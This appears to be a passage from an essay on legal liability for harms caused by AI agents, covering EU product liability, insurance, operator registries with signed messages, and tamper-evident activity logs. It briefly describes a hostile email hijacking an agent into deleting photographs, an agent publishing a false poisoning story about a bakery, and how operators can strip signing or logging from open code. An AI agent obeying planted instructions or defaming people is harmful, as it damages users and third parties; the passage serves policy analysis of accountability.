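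If Marta used the free version of OpenClaw, the EU directive probably gives Ben no claim against its developers. If she used a company's paid version and it was defective, the company could owe him the full amount. Marta's carelessness would not reduce that sum, because she is a third party to Ben's claim. If the photographs had been Marta's own, her carelessness could have reduced what the company owed her.

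Now suppose Marta is careful. She installs every update, turns on the sandbox and requires approval for deletions, but a stranger's email exploits an unknown flaw in the harness and the agent deletes the photographs anyway. The stranger is to blame but will probably never pay. Marta took reasonable care, so a negligence claim against her should fail. Ben may get nothing if the agent was the free version. If it was the paid version and the flaw made the product defective, the company may still owe him full compensation, because an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce its liability.

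That may seem hard on a company as careful as Marta, but the company can spread the cost over its customers, unlike volunteers who give software away. Insurance could spread the cost among users of free agents. If one careful operator in a thousand caused a €5,000 loss each year, covering those losses would take €5 per operator a year, plus the insurer's costs.

Fortune (2026) reports on a proposed standard that would use escrow and insurance for agents' transactions. Its designers want to close a "guarantee gap": safety techniques make an agent probably reliable, but users need promises they can enforce. Insurers would first need to know what each agent can access and how often similar agents cause losses.

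In the third case, an agent on a rented server publishes a false story that a bakery has poisoned a customer, and nobody can find the agent's operator. The operator may have ordered the story, neglected the agent or lost control of it to someone else. The baker can't find out which of these happened, or sue an unknown person. The website that published the story is easy to find and should remove it once the baker shows that it is false. Making the website pay for the original post would be harder to justify, because the main reason for choosing the website would be that the baker could find it. The company that rents out the server and the model provider may know who paid them, but the baker would probably need a court order to get a name.

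### Finding the operator

Jin and colleagues treat traceability as one of four main areas of concern about OpenClaw, alongside security, privacy and ethics. An identifier could help the baker. In one possible design, each operator registers and receives a secret key, which the harness uses to sign every message the agent sends. A website checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't create new signatures. The registry stores the operator's name but releases it only under a court order.

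The privacy objection is serious even with that protection. A signature that stays the same everywhere lets websites combine their records of what a person's agent has read, bought and written. Using a different key for each website would prevent this, but the registry could still link the keys. Someone could steal its records, or a government could demand them to identify a critic.

If an agent's code is open, its operator can delete the part that signs messages. Websites could refuse unsigned agents, but an agent can control an ordinary browser and pose as a person. To stop that, websites would have to make human visitors prove that they are human, which would somewhat reduce everyone's privacy. Criminals could also buy or steal registered identities, as they already do with accounts for commercial models.

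Identifiers would therefore work best on careless operators, who rarely change the defaults. They would still be useful, since strangers need to reach those operators when an agent misbehaves. An identifier can also point to the wrong person. If an outsider hijacks Marta's agent, its messages will still carry her valid signature.

An activity log could clear her by showing the hostile email and the actions that followed. The log would need little storage. If the harness saves each item once, the 400-step run in the earlier cost example comes to 810,000 tokens of text, or about three megabytes. The harness can also include in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if someone later changes an entry, the code after it no longer matches. An operator could still alter the log after an incident and recalculate all the codes, and this would go undetected unless an outside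 service held a copy of the latest code.

But a log may be incomplete, as it was in the Codex incident. The logs of an agent with access to email also contain other people's emails, so keeping them for years gives thieves another target. And when the code is open, an operator can switch off logging as easily as signing.

The European Union's directive gives commercial manufacturers a mixed incentive to keep logs. If a manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence when a court requires it, the court presumes the product was defective. But a manufacturer only has to disclose evidence at its disposal, so a company that never kept logs may have nothing to hand over.
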